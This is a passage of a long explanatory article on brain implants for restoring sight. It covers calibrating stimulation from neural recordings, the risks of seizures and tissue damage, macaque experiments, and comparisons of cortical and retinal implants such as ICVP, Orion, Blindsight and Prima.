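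The study offers no evidence of more useful vision. UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech don't describe any test in which the man used the implant to find, recognise or avoid something. The review *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* concludes that evidence from the wider field still mainly supports using visual cortex stimulation to perceive simple shapes and letters and to locate objects.

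### The 2025 study of two blind volunteers

The Elche group had already found a link between recorded brain activity and what blind people reported seeing. In a November 2025 *Science Advances* paper, Fabrizio Grani, later a joint first author of the *Neuron* study, and his colleagues studied two blind volunteers with Utah arrays. They compared these reports with recordings from the electrodes around the stimulated ones.

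Neural activity was systematically higher in both volunteers when they reported a phosphene. Grani and colleagues also varied the current, pulse frequency and pulse-train length to see how each affected the phosphenes' brightness. Xing Chen of the University of Pittsburgh, one of the four researchers, says higher frequencies and longer trains made the phosphenes brighter in one volunteer, and that the recorded activity was significantly related to the brightness. To her knowledge, nobody had studied this relationship in such detail with penetrating electrodes in blind people.

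Grani and colleagues also delivered two pulse trains in succession. Both volunteers saw two separate flashes when the interval was around 300 milliseconds, and the recorded activity correlated with whether they saw one flash or two. Chen compares this to the refresh rate of a monitor. At that interval, an electrode could produce at most about three distinct flashes a second, far fewer than the images a camera captures. The picture could still look steady, since the frames of a film also merge, but fast movement could be hard to show.

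These relationships hold on average, but individual trials can be exceptions. For example, the group's first participant saw weak phosphenes even though the activity had fallen.

According to Harvard researcher John Pezaris, the 2025 study examined individual phosphenes rather than shapes or scenes. In the *Neuron* study, the researchers used many combinations of electrodes and also tried to predict shape, size and colour. UC Santa Barbara doesn't say whether the man was one of the two volunteers in the 2025 study. If he was, the two studies are not independent evidence.

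Pezaris was the most enthusiastic about the 2025 paper's achievements. He said Grani and colleagues appear to have solved two important problems: how to calibrate an electrode's current reliably without depending on the patient's judgement, and how to automate this for implants with many electrodes. He declared no conflicts of interest.

The other three researchers all have ties to Eduardo Fernández, who led the work:

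- Antonio Lozano, who calls the link between recordings and percepts "a major breakthrough", works in Fernández's group. Fernández also co-supervised his doctorate, though Lozano was working elsewhere during the experiments.
- Chris Klink of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience says that his laboratory collaborates with Fernández's but was not involved in the study.
- Chen has written several papers with Fernández. She is also a co-founder and shareholder of Phosphoenix, a neurotechnology company.

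Such ties are probably hard to avoid in a field this small, and the three researchers disclosed them. But "solved" seems too strong for results from two people, with the brightness result coming from only one. A significant correlation also doesn't show how often a current chosen from the recordings would be wrong. Pezaris himself expects other teams to try to confirm the findings, and he points out that six-month implants can't show whether the method would keep working for years.

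### Calibration from recordings

Recordings could replace many of the reports that researchers now need to set the current for each electrode. One possible procedure is:

1. Stimulate a small number of electrodes at several currents, record the response and ask the person whether they saw a phosphene.
2. Fit a curve that relates the response to the chance of seeing one.
3. On the remaining electrodes, raise the current until the response reaches the level at which the chance is 50%, without asking the person anything.
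4. Ask about a few of these electrodes as a check.

A common choice for the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx))),

where P is the chance of a phosphene, x is the increase in firing, and a and b are the numbers to fit. If a is −4 and b is 0.2 per spike per second, an increase of 10 spikes per second gives a 12% chance, 20 gives 50% and 30 gives 88%. The procedure would therefore aim for an increase of 20 spikes per second. It assumes that one curve suits every electrode, which may not be true when some electrodes record much better than others. A device might need to compare each response with that electrode's usual activity.

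Finding the threshold of each electrode in a 1,000-electrode implant by asking the user what they see would take about three and a half to five hours, at the pace of the Elche group's tests on its first participant. The user would have to repeat the session whenever the thresholds drifted. Testing brightness or several electrodes at once as well would take much longer.

Automatic calibration removes the need to question the patient, but Klink points out that it would still require many repetitions of stimulation, and that a substantial share of them would make the patient see phosphenes. The volunteers in the experiments seemed eager to perform well, he says, but someone using a prosthesis at home might feel differently about long runs of meaningless flashes. He thinks developers should consider carefully how to build such a system into a device and explain it to patients. They might be able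 to shorten the calibration sessions by using brain responses to the stimulation delivered during normal use.

Mapping the positions of phosphenes may not require stimulation. *Large scale mapping of artificial perceptions for neuroprostheses* introduces NEUmap, a largely automated method that maps them from patterns in the spontaneous activity of the visual cortex. This would avoid the errors that unsteady gaze and spontaneous phosphenes cause in people's reports. A prosthesis might use NEUmap for positions and the recordings that Grani and colleagues used to help with thresholds and brightness.

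### What the reports leave uncertain

Researchers who calibrate from recordings still have to ask participants for some reports, because a decoder has to be trained on what people say they saw. Any errors in those reports go into its training data. Even sighted people make such errors. Bosking and colleagues found that their patients sometimes failed to report at least one phosphene, and had difficulty describing the pattern accurately when more than three electrodes were active.

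Shape is especially hard to report. In *Beyond Sight* (Granley, Pogoncheff and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Santa Barbara and Elche recorded the shapes that a blind participant with a 96-electrode array saw. After every ten stimulations of an electrode, the participant described the phosphene and drew it. A sighted researcher then refined the drawing in a long discussion with the participant, who could not see the result. The 90 trials used only three electrodes but produced nine distinct drawings. The drawings alone can't show whether the phosphenes or the descriptions changed between runs.

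Random errors in the reports would lower the scores of both decoders, so they are unlikely to explain why the decoder using the recordings scored higher in the *Neuron* study. Errors that depend on the state of the brain could help explain it. If the man was less attentive on some trials, his cortex might have responded less strongly and he might also have missed a faint phosphene. The recordings would then predict his reports partly because both depended on attention.

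What the participant perceived could also influence the recorded activity, because higher visual areas send signals back to V1. In the *Beyond Sight* experiment, the participant had to remember each phosphene for three to five seconds and then picture it again after a sound. Activity in V1 differed from its spontaneous level during both periods, although no current was flowing. The researchers trained a classifier on activity from the picturing period to identify which of three electrodes they had stimulated. It was right 97% of the time when tested on activity from the memory period and 88% of the time on activity during stimulation, compared with 33% for guessing.

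These scores may be too high, because the researchers stimulated the same electrode ten times in a row. A slow drift in the recordings could have helped the classifier recognise each run of trials instead of the phosphene. But if the result is right, some activity in V1 reflects what a person is remembering or imagining.

The model from the *Neuron* study could help researchers better test whether the recorded activity causes what the man sees. Different combinations of currents can sometimes produce nearly the same recorded activity, so researchers could search for two such combinations and ask him to compare the phosphenes. If the phosphenes look the same, the recorded activity probably captures most of what determines his perception. If they look different, neurons that the array doesn't record must be contributing. UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech don't report such a test.

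Unrecorded neurons could well contribute to what the participant sees, because the array covers only a small patch of cortex and perception also depends on areas further along the visual pathway. Pezaris notes that the patient's brain still has to interpret the pattern, and that earlier visual experience and cognitive factors can influence the result. Two people with the same activity at 96 recording sites might therefore see different things.

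### Stimulating higher visual areas in macaques

Stronger evidence of cause comes from changing neural activity and measuring whether perception changes too. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Johannes Mehrer and colleagues tried this in two sighted macaques. They stimulated the inferior temporal cortex, a higher visual area whose neurons respond to complex objects such as faces. V1, by contrast, mostly represents simple local features, such as the position and orientation of a bar.

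A site's position in inferior temporal cortex is a poor guide to where in the visual field its neurons respond, so researchers can't choose sites from a map as they do in V1. Mehrer and colleagues used an image-recognition network whose artificial neurons lie on a simulated sheet of cortex. They showed 4,000 images to the monkeys and the network, then moved a simulated electrode array around the sheet until the simulated array's responses best matched those of the real one.

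They then simulated the stimulation. In the model, a current changes the activity of a neuron at distance d from the electrode by

Δr = min(30 + γf, 200) × exp(−d/λ),

where f is the pulse frequency and γ sets how strongly it drives the neurons. The change can't exceed 200 spikes per second. It falls to 37% of its maximum at distance λ, which grows with the current.

For each candidate site, the researchers generated sequences of seven images that changed gradually in a way that should raise or lower the site's activity. The monkey saw an image and chose whether it looked more like the first or the last image in the sequence. The model predicted which pairs of site and sequence would let stimulation bias this choice most, and the researchers tested those pairs in the monkeys, mixing in trials without stimulation.

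In the first experiment, the predicted and measured shifts were correlated in both monkeys (0.58 in one and 0.53 in the other), although the model tended to overestimate their size. However, the monkeys' choices did not shift significantly in the intended direction overall. The researchers repeated the experiment with more candidate sites, but only in one monkey because the other's recordings had deteriorated. This time the choices shifted significantly (p = 0.043), but the model no longer predicted which combinations would work best (correlation 0.09).

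So neither experiment showed both an overall shift and accurate predictions of its size. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they still need to test randomly chosen sites and images for comparison. Without that test, the shift in the second experiment shows that stimulation can influence a monkey's choices, but not that the model was needed to choose the stimulation.

The researchers hope that stimulating higher visual areas could one day make blind people see whole objects instead of patterns of spots. They cite an epilepsy patient who, when doctors stimulated a face-selective area, saw illusory faces on whatever he was looking at. But he and the macaques could see, so the stimulation altered an existing image. According to the review *Electrical Stimulation of Visual Cortex*, stimulating higher visual areas alone usually produces no percept, though training may enable people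 to use the signals.

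## What lower stimulation current is worth

The patterns chosen with the model used less current than the comparison patterns, but UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech do not say how much less. The value of the reduction depends on its size and on whether the current fell at each electrode, across the whole array, or both.

### Current, charge and charge density

Current is the rate at which charge flows, and safety limits are mostly set in terms of charge. The charge per phase is the current multiplied by the duration of one of the pulse's two phases. At the mean threshold of the Elche group's first participant,

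Q = 66.8 microamperes × 170 microseconds ≈ 11.4 nanocoulombs.

Fernández and colleagues give a measured average of 11.2 nanocoulombs, with a range of 1.2 to 20.4 across the electrodes.

Charge density is the charge per phase divided by the area of the electrode's exposed tip. The published figures imply a tip area of about 3,000 square micrometres, so 11.4 nanocoulombs corresponds to roughly 380 microcoulombs per square centimetre. The real density was probably lower, because the iridium oxide coating gives each tip an effective surface area much larger than its geometric area.

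Over a train of 50 pulses lasting about 167 milliseconds, the electrode delivers a total of about 570 nanocoulombs in the pulses' first phases and takes the same amount back in their second phases.

When several electrodes are active, the charge at each tip and the total charge can move in opposite directions. The participant's mean thresholds for one electrode and for four neighbours show this:

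| At threshold | One electrode | Four neighbouring electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| Current per electrode | 66.8 microamperes | 48 microamperes |
| Charge per phase, per electrode | 11.4 nanocoulombs | 8.2 nanocoulombs |
| Charge density | 380 microcoulombs/cm² | 270 microcoulombs/cm² |
| Total charge per phase | 11.4 nanocoulombs | 32.6 nanocoulombs |

A method that spreads the stimulation over more electrodes could therefore deliver less charge at each tip while putting nearly three times as much total charge into the cortex. Less charge at each tip should mainly protect the electrode and the tissue beside it. Total charge probably matters more for seizure risk and power use.

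Lowering the current also lowers the charge, as long as the pulses don't get longer. DeepTech describes the search as adjusting the current on each electrode, so the pulse length was probably fixed.

### Seizures

Stimulation can cause a seizure if it makes many neurons fire together and the activity then sustains itself. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* counts 40 people known to have had implants in the visual cortex. Stimulation caused seizures in eight of them, and one died. The count includes people with surface implants, which need far more current than needles.

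Penetrating electrodes can cause seizures too. After researchers stopped stimulating one electrode in Schmidt's participant, she kept seeing a small grey-white phosphene. It brightened, grew and flickered in colours until it covered half her visual field for several minutes. The same thing happened when they tried the electrode again weeks later, and they did not use it after that.

The EEG paper describes seizures in two blind men with penetrating electrodes. In the first man, the researchers stimulated all 16 electrodes of one small array almost simultaneously, at 60 microamperes each for one second. This produced no phosphene, so they repeated it, and a seizure followed. He had slept badly the night before, and the researchers had recorded several after-discharges, bursts of rhythmic brain activity that continue after the current stops. The second man had a brief seizure while the researchers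 were switching between two arrays at only 29 microamperes. They recognised it as a seizure when they reviewed the recording several days later.

Both currents are below the mean threshold of the first Elche participant, who had no seizures in about 540 hours of stimulation, so the current at each electrode is a poor guide to seizure risk by itself. In the first man, the 16 electrodes together delivered 192 nanocoulombs per phase (16 × 12), and repetition and poor sleep may also have contributed.

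Xing Chen, commenting on the 2025 study for Science Media Centre Spain, said that recordings could help researchers deliver just enough current for useful vision and avoid excessive stimulation, which has caused seizures. The two men's implants could not record, so the researchers had to watch for after-discharges through scalp electrodes. An array like the one in Elche could probably detect them more easily, and a device could then stop the stimulation. That might protect the user more than a modest cut in current would.

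### Damage to tissue and electrodes

Stimulation can also cause damage without causing a seizure. A metal electrode carries electrons and the surrounding fluid carries ions, so charge can pass between them only through chemical reactions or a build-up of charge at the surface. The second phase of a pulse normally reverses these changes. If the voltage at the surface gets too high, irreversible reactions begin, usually with the splitting of water, according to *Electrochemical and electrophysiological considerations for clinical high channel count neural interfaces* (2023). Platinum electrodes can dissolve, which wears them out and may release toxic products. Stimulation may also make neurons fire so much that they harm themselves or their neighbours.

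Researchers often judge whether stimulation is safe with a formula that Shannon published in 1992:

log D = k − log Q,

where D is the charge density in microcoulombs per square centimetre, Q is the charge per phase in microcoulombs, and the logarithms are to base 10. *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode* puts the boundary between safe and unsafe stimulation at a k between 1.5 and 2.0. This means that D × Q should stay below about 32 on the stricter limit, or 100 on the looser one.

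At the first Elche participant's mean threshold, D × Q is 380 × 0.0114 ≈ 4.3, which gives a k of about 0.6. For the electrode with the highest threshold, k is about 1.1, and both values are within the limit.

But the formula is based on flat platinum discs on the brain's surface. *A universal model of electrochemical safety limits in vivo for electrophysiological stimulation* (2022) points out that it leaves out the pulse width and the electrode's shape and material. *Spatial Transcriptomics as a Novel Approach to Redefine Electrical Stimulation Safety* (2022) adds that it omits the pulse rate and the share of time the stimulation is on, and that cells can be under stress without visible damage. The formula also treats each electrode separately, so it can't show whether 16 electrodes are safe together.

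The formula can be too strict. The iridium oxide-coated Barostim electrode, which stimulates pressure sensors in a neck artery, caused no tissue damage at charge densities well above the formula's limit. But the formula may be too lenient for needles in the cortex.

McCreery, Han and colleagues tested this in cats in *Configuring intracortical microelectrode arrays and stimulus parameters to minimize neuron loss* (2021). They implanted 15 arrays of 16 penetrating electrodes and stimulated half the electrodes in each array for seven hours a day over 20 days. They then counted the surviving neurons around the stimulated and unstimulated electrodes, which separated the effect of the current from the damage caused by inserting the electrodes.

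At 2 nanocoulombs per phase, the stimulation killed few neurons. At 8 nanocoulombs, it killed 20% to 50% of those within 250 micrometres, even though these arrays had a k of only 0.2 to 0.5, far below Shannon's limit. The loss depended strongly on charge per phase but not significantly on charge density, which suggests that overactivity did more harm than chemical reactions at the electrode.

The mean threshold in the first Elche participant, 11.4 nanocoulombs, is above the level that killed many neurons in the cats. Her neurons may not have died at the same rate, because the cats received far more stimulation. Each stimulated electrode in the cats delivered 50 pulses a second for 140 hours, or about 25 million pulses. If the *Neuron* study used the group's usual 50-pulse trains, an electrode that was active in all 6,302 recorded stimulations would have delivered about 315,000 pulses, about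 one-eightieth as many. Any other tests would add to that number.

Results from monkeys are more reassuring. *The effects of chronic intracortical microstimulation on neural tissue* (2015) reports that long-term stimulation through Utah arrays caused minimal tissue damage and no detectable loss of fine movement. The review *Effects of central nervous system electrical stimulation on non-neuronal cells* (2022) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which monkeys received 10 to 100 microamperes for four hours a day, five days a week, for six months. The tissue had considerable damage, but the researchers detected no extra damage from the current. They graded the tissue by eye, which may be less sensitive than counting neurons, so damage from the implant itself could have hidden a moderate loss of neurons.

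If the cat results apply to people, even a moderate reduction in current could be valuable. In the cats, halving the charge from 8 to 4 nanocoulombs reduced the average loss within 250 micrometres from about 35% to about 6% on the side of the needle facing the electrode. Getting down to 2 nanocoulombs would be much harder, because with 170-microsecond pulses that is about 12 microamperes, more than 80% below the first participant's mean threshold.

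### How a model might save current

The university statements and DeepTech don't explain why the model's patterns needed less current. There are several plausible hypotheses:

- **More sensitive electrodes.** If two electrodes affect many of the same neurons, a model could learn to use the one with the lower threshold.
- **Helpful interactions.** Neighbouring electrodes can reinforce each other, so a model that predicts their combined effect could lower the current at each.
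- **The state of the brain.** When the cortex is already active or easily excited, less current may be enough. In the earlier invented example with two electrodes, the more active resting state reduced the total from 50 to 40 microamperes. A fixed pattern would use 50 every time.
- **An explicit preference.** The researchers may have added a penalty for high currents to the search. If they did not, the saving was a by-product of matching the target.

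The researchers could separate some of these by testing versions of the model. For example, if the reduction in current disappeared when they withheld the resting activity, it would have come from adapting to the state of the brain. Comparing the phosphenes would also help. In the first participant, more current made them brighter, so a pattern that matches the recorded activity with less current could still produce a dimmer phosphene if it activates fewer neurons that the array can't record.

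Lowering the current may also prevent less overactivity than the size of the reduction suggests. If the model produces the same target activity as before, neurons near the recording sites fire just as much. The benefit would come mainly from sparing other neurons that the conventional patterns activated unnecessarily.

### Less spread, less power and more electrodes

Lower current should activate a smaller patch of cortex. In the simulator from van der Grinten and colleagues, the diameter of the patch is proportional to the square root of the current. A hypothetical 30% reduction in current would shrink a patch from 0.63 to 0.53 millimetres. Neighbouring electrodes are 0.4 millimetres apart, so their patches would still overlap until the current fell to 27 microamperes, 60% below the mean threshold. Smaller patches also might not produce smaller phosphenes, since the size of the first participant's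 phosphenes did not change significantly with the current.

Heat from the stimulation falls faster than the current. The power that a current I turns into heat in a resistance R is

P = I²R.

At 66.8 microamperes and the first participant's average impedance of 47 kilohms, stimulation produces about 0.2 milliwatts of heat per electrode while the current flows. The current flows for only a tenth of each train, so the average is roughly 0.02 milliwatts per electrode, or 20 milliwatts for 1,000 electrodes active at once. Cutting the current by 30% would roughly halve this heat, because heat scales with the square of the current (0.7² = 0.49).

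The saving in battery power would probably be smaller. Many stimulators draw their current from a fixed voltage, so their power use falls only in proportion to the current. A wireless implant also needs power for its radio link and recording amplifiers, and running the neural network takes additional power. The first participant's array was wired to equipment outside her head, so the power saving matters little for that kind of implant. It would matter more in a wireless device with many arrays.

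Lower currents could also let a prosthesis use more electrodes at once. Under a hypothetical safety cap of 1,000 microamperes in total, a device could activate 14 electrodes at 66.8 microamperes each, or 21 if each needed 30% less current. The equipment can also limit the number, as the first participant's stimulator could drive only 16 electrodes at once, however small the current.

Fernández and colleagues suggest interleaving, or having electrodes take turns, so that their currents don't add up. At 300 pulses a second, each electrode starts a new pulse every 3.3 milliseconds. Each pulse takes 0.4 milliseconds, including a short gap between its phases, so eight electrodes could take turns without overlapping. Interleaving lowers the peak current but not the total charge over the pulse train, so using less current may reduce the risk of seizures more.

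### Short experiments and long-term safety

DeepTech notes that the implant came out after six months, so its long-term safety is unknown. Alfaro and colleagues list the response of brain tissue to long-term stimulation among the main unknowns. The *Neuron* study measured how much current the patterns used but did not measure harm. McCreery and colleagues could count neurons because they examined the cats' brains after death. In a living participant, researchers must rely on indirect signs, such as thresholds and the quality of the recordings.

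These signs can reveal some problems. In two cats stimulated at 4 or 8 nanocoulombs, the current needed to produce a response further down the nervous system rose from below 8 microamperes to above 15. In a cat stimulated at 2 nanocoulombs, it did not measurably change. But scar tissue or a failing electrode could also raise this threshold, and a stable threshold doesn't rule out a moderate loss of neurons.

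One participant also provides little evidence about seizure risk. If the true risk were 20%, as in the historical count, four out of five people would still have no seizure.

Daily use would involve far more stimulation than these experiments. An electrode active for a tenth of a 12-hour day, at 300 pulses a second, would deliver about 1.3 million pulses. In less than three weeks, it would deliver more than the 25 million pulses that each stimulated electrode delivered in the cats. A lower current would make each pulse weaker, but researchers would still have to test whether years of stimulation are safe.

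## What a usable prosthesis would still need

The *Neuron* study improved one step in a prosthesis, choosing the currents that produce a wanted pattern of neural activity. A device for everyday use would also have to cover more of the scene, keep working for years, run without a connector through the skin, and have software that selects what to show.

### More electrodes and wider coverage

How much of the scene an array covers depends on where it sits in V1's map. A common approximation for the human map is

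M = 17.3 / (E + 0.75),

where M is the cortical magnification in millimetres per degree, and E is the distance from the centre of gaze in degrees. At 2 degrees, M is about 6.3, so a Utah array 4 millimetres wide covers roughly 0.6 degrees. At 10 degrees it covers about 2.5 degrees, slightly more than the width of a thumb at arm's length. The strip of cortex that handles a line from the centre of gaze out to 10 degrees is about 46 millimetres long, so covering it would take about 12 arrays end to end.

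Surgeons can't easily place arrays that way, because much of V1 is inside a fold. John Pezaris told Science Media Centre Spain that, with current technology, several arrays would give small, isolated islands of vision. Covering both halves of the visual field would also require implants in both hemispheres. The Elche group's first participant and the first recipient of the Intracortical Visual Prosthesis (ICVP), a wireless implant from the Illinois Institute of Technology, had implants only in the right hemisphere.

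Researchers have tested larger systems in monkeys. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in neuroprostheses*, describe a 1,024-channel implant that conveyed the direction of motion with 70 to 80% accuracy when electrodes were active in sequence. *Flexible Polymer Electrodes for Stable Prosthetic Visual Perception in Mice* cites evidence that monkeys with several Utah arrays perceived shapes when multiple electrodes were active at once. This suggests that simultaneous stimulation can work with needle electrodes if they cover enough of the visual map.

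The study's method can't widen the field of view, though lower currents might let more electrodes work at the same time. Adding electrodes makes the model harder to train because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Electrodes far apart probably interact little, so researchers might train a separate model for each cluster of nearby electrodes.

### Electrodes that last

Utah arrays lose function over time. According to *Flexible Polymer Electrodes*, the materials can break down, the electrodes can corrode, and the brain reacts to the implant as a foreign body. Silicon arrays are also too rigid to follow the brain as it moves with each breath and heartbeat, which increases scarring and raises the current needed to produce a phosphene.

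Surface electrodes have been more reliable. Vivani Medical's *Vivani Subsidiary Cortigent Presents Promising 6-Year Early Feasibility Study Results* (2026) reports that fewer than 4% of the electrodes (at most 14 of 360) in six people with Orion stopped working during the study.

If researchers keep retraining the model, it could compensate for some ageing, for example by shifting current from a weakening electrode to its neighbours. But the method also depends on recording, which may fail first. An electrode surrounded by scar tissue might still activate neurons with a stronger current, yet be too far from them to detect their firing. A closed-loop device would therefore need a way to keep working when it can stimulate but no longer record.

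### Wireless hardware and recalibration at home

The ICVP shows that a wireless implant with hundreds of penetrating electrodes is feasible. According to *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing*, each stimulator is 5 millimetres across and has 16 stimulating electrodes. A 9-centimetre coil outside the head sends commands at 1.125 megabits a second and supplies power, so the implant needs no battery. But the stimulators can't record brain activity, so the *Neuron* study's method would not work with them.

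Adding recording would give the implant more data to send. If each electrode took 30,000 samples a second at 16 bits, 96 electrodes would produce 46 megabits a second, about 40 times the ICVP's command rate. The implant could instead count spikes and send one 8-bit number per electrode every 10 milliseconds. That would require only 0.08 megabits a second for 96 electrodes, or 0.44 for the 544 in the newest ICVP, but it would discard detail that a model might use.

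He and colleagues warn that power and heat limit how much computing an implant can do. This is probably a bigger problem for amplifiers and artefact removal than for the neural network, which could run on a processor outside the body, like the one Orion users already wear on a belt.

The study's method could help most with recalibration. The Illinois team measured thresholds for 2,030 combinations of electrodes and settings, some up to 55 times and over periods of up to 1,022 days. That much testing would be impractical at home. Calibrating from recordings would reduce the work, and a pretrained model might need only a short update.

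A device that changes its own currents at home must also detect dangerous brain activity, such as the after-discharges that can precede a seizure. The first ICVP participant had one while a camera controlled the stimulation. He wore a stop button, but the researchers worried that a user might not notice such an event. They also couldn't record his scalp EEG while he walked around. A recording implant would avoid this problem, but its software would have to distinguish after-discharges from the intended response.

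### From a camera image to a neural target

A camera-driven prosthesis involves three conversions:

camera image → what the person should see → activity in the cortex → currents.

UC Santa Barbara describes the search as starting from a desired pattern of cortical activity, so the study addressed only the last conversion.

The other requirements are difficult to meet. For example, a door 2 metres high and 0.9 metres wide, seen from 3 metres away, takes up about 37 by 17 degrees of the visual field. An array that covers 2.5 degrees would show only a short piece of one edge. If the software shrank the image by a factor of 15, the whole door would fit, as a rectangle about ten electrodes high and five wide.

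The obvious target, more activity at every recording site on the outline and none elsewhere, repeats the pixel assumption with recording sites in place of electrodes. The model can help produce the chosen activity, but it can't guarantee that the user will see each active site as a dot or a row of them as a line. In natural vision, many V1 neurons respond to edges at particular angles, and their firing changes quickly after an image appears. Two patterns could have the same average activity at 96 sites and still involve different neurons firing at different times.

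Researchers can't show a completely blind person a real door, record the brain's response and try to reproduce it, as they could with a sighted person. They could estimate the response from sighted volunteers or a computer model of the visual cortex, but they would still need to know which kinds of edges each site in the blind person's cortex represents, and measuring that normally requires showing the person images. Even if they knew the correct natural pattern, the available electrodes might not be able to produce it.

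Another option is to start from the participant's own reports. Researchers could combine the forward model f with a decoder h that estimates the percept from the predicted activity. Given the resting activity b, a computer could then search for the stimulation pattern s that minimises

‖h(f(s, b)) − p*‖²,

where p* describes the wanted percept, such as its size and shape. Nobody would have to specify the neural activity by hand.

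This approach only works for percepts similar to those in the training data. The man saw spots, patches and simple shapes, so his reports can't show which activity would make him see a door. The search could also pick a pattern that scores well only because of an error in either model. Researchers might extend the range gradually by aiming for a short line, asking him what he saw and adding the answer to the data, then trying a longer line or a corner. This is probably the most practical route, but it would require some of the questioning that recordings were supposed to replace.

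A prosthesis could also use an arbitrary code, as Dobelle's braille did. The patterns would need to be distinct and repeatable without having to resemble anything, which suits a method that controls neural activity well. But if software can recognise a door and flash a symbol for it, a phone could say "door" without brain surgery. Sight also shows where the door is, so a useful code would have to preserve position.

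Recognising a face is harder than recognising a door because it depends on small differences in the shape and spacing of many features. According to Laws, the ICVP team does not expect its device to let people see the faces of their loved ones.

The ICVP does not use neural targets. Its software links each group of electrodes to the part of the camera image where the group's phosphene appears, and turns the group on if that part is bright enough. It updates the list of active groups about 20 times a second. In one test without the camera, phosphenes persisted for up to 14 seconds after stimulation stopped. If that happened in everyday use, old parts of the scene would stay visible through about 280 updates. A good neural target would therefore need to specify how activity ends as well as how it begins.

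The software must also track eye movements. Suppose a phosphene appears 5 degrees to the left of the centre of gaze, and the person looks 10 degrees to the right without turning their head. The phosphene now appears 5 degrees to the right of straight ahead. A camera mounted on glasses does not move with the eyes, so the software has to take that phosphene's brightness from a different part of the image.

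### The other cortical implants

Zhou and colleagues, Laws and Vivani Medical give most of the figures in this comparison:

| Programme | Electrodes | People | Duration | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elche trial | 96 or 100 | 4 by early 2026 | 6 months each | Some letters; pointing to a square on a screen |
| ICVP | 400, 512 and 544 | 3 | First implant in 2022, still in place | Coarse stripes; telling occupied chairs from empty ones |
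| Orion | 60, on the surface | 6 | Up to 6 years | Locating a square; detecting movement |
| Blindsight | 3,072 in an early Neuralink system | None announced | None | Monkeys looked towards virtual targets |

The number of electrodes in an implant is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence for it. Orion has the fewest electrodes, but the longest follow-up and the most participants. All six participants were better at finding a small square on a screen and detecting movement with the system on than off. Observers also rated the system's effect on each participant's functional vision and well-being as positive or mildly positive.

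Comparing performance with the system on and off leaves some doubt about whether the image itself helps, because a person knows when they are seeing phosphenes and may try harder. A stricter test would add a third condition, with the implant on but producing phosphenes that don't match the scene. If people did better with the correct image than with the mismatched one, the information in it must have helped them.

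Nine months after surgery, the first ICVP participant had a visual acuity of 2.3 logMAR or better, measured with striped patterns. A score of 2.3 means the stripes had to be about 200 times as wide as the finest ones a person with normal sight can see (10^2.3 ≈ 200). With an ordinary or a thermal camera, he could also tell which way someone was walking and whether a chair was occupied. These were proof-of-concept tests in one person.

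Laws reports that Rush University Medical Center in Chicago announced the third implantation on 29 October 2026. Surgeons implanted 34 stimulators at planned locations, whereas in the first two operations they had chosen the positions themselves. The team says the device does not replace a cane or guide dog and compares the view to looking through the holes of a colander. The team next plans to move from the laboratory to participants' daily lives.

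Neuralink had not announced a human Blindsight implant by early December 2026. On 3 December, Radar Digital's *Neuralink presents Blindsight implant to restore vision* reported that Elon Musk, Neuralink's co-founder, had again promised the first one soon, without giving a date. The next day, Delgado's *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk* (2026) still described it as a future event.

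Musk's earlier dates for the first implant have passed. In 2025 he said it could come in early 2026, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, according to Insight News' *Musk says Neuralink could restore vision to blind next year*. AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* cites a June 2025 forecast of six to twelve months. By November 2026 he was saying that the device was ready from an engineering standpoint and waiting only for regulators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*.

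The trade blog NeuraBC expects Neuralink to implant the first Blindsight device before the end of 2026. But its article *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) notes that Neuralink has no vision trial on the US registry. The FDA has given Blindsight a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval.

The best published evidence for Blindsight comes from monkeys. In June 2025 a Neuralink engineer reported that stimulation made them look towards virtual targets in more than two-thirds of trials. This suggests they saw something in roughly the right place, but not that they saw a shape. Musk says the device will help people who have never seen, a group that Eduardo Fernández does not currently consider suitable for a cortical implant.

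### Proof in daily life

Better scores in a laboratory may not be enough to keep people using a prosthesis. Argus II, the retinal implant from Orion's original developer, improved localisation and mobility for up to five years in some groups. Yet in one long-term study that Zhou and colleagues cite, all ten participants had stopped using it, after an average of 3.34 years. Their main reasons were its poor performance and image quality, and the mental effort it required.

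The *Neuron* study's method might reduce that effort if it makes phosphenes more consistent. Researchers could test this by comparing how well a person does tasks such as finding a doorway using the method, conventional stimulation, and a cane or phone.

EyeSmart's *Neuralink joins pioneering clinical trial for bionic eye technology* describes a trial that may provide some of these measurements. Michael Beyeler leads the trial, with Miguel Hernández University and Neuralink as collaborators. Its goals include measuring how accurately participants distinguish patterns and how well they understand scenes.

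### What a retinal implant offers, and to whom

Prima, the implant that Science Corporation can now sell in Europe, largely avoids the target problem. A camera on a pair of glasses captures the scene, and a projector sends it into the eye as near-infrared light. The implant's 378 pixels turn the light into small currents that stimulate the surviving retinal cells. Those cells pass signals on to the brain, so the designers don't have to work out which activity in the cortex would make a person see a letter.

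Prima is for people with advanced age-related macular degeneration, who lose the light-sensitive cells in the centre of the retina but keep other retinal cells and usually their peripheral vision. The disease affects more than 5 million people, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. In a trial of 38 people, 81% had a clinically meaningful improvement in visual acuity after a year. The average gain was 25.5 letters, or about five lines on an eye chart.

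Science Corporation is also testing Prima in Stargardt disease, an inherited condition that destroys central vision. IT之家's *Neuralink前总裁的视力芯片，让遗传性眼病患者重新读出了单词* (2026) reports that the first Stargardt patient received the implant in Sydney in May 2026. The company says the patient saw single letters in the first training session and read words in the second.

The view is still small and black and white. Max Hodak, the company's chief executive, compares it to looking through a straw. Smaller pixels could sharpen the image, and Zhou and colleagues expect that shrinking them from 100 to 22 micrometres would improve acuity from 20/420 to 20/80. At 20/80, a person can read at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can read at 80. The price will also limit access, since Landymore reports that each device is expected to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

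Prima could not have helped the Elche group's first participant, whose optic nerves were damaged. For people like her, the alternative to a cortical implant is no artificial vision. That makes modest results more valuable, but it may also make people more willing to accept a risky operation or a device with an uncertain future.

### What participants are owed

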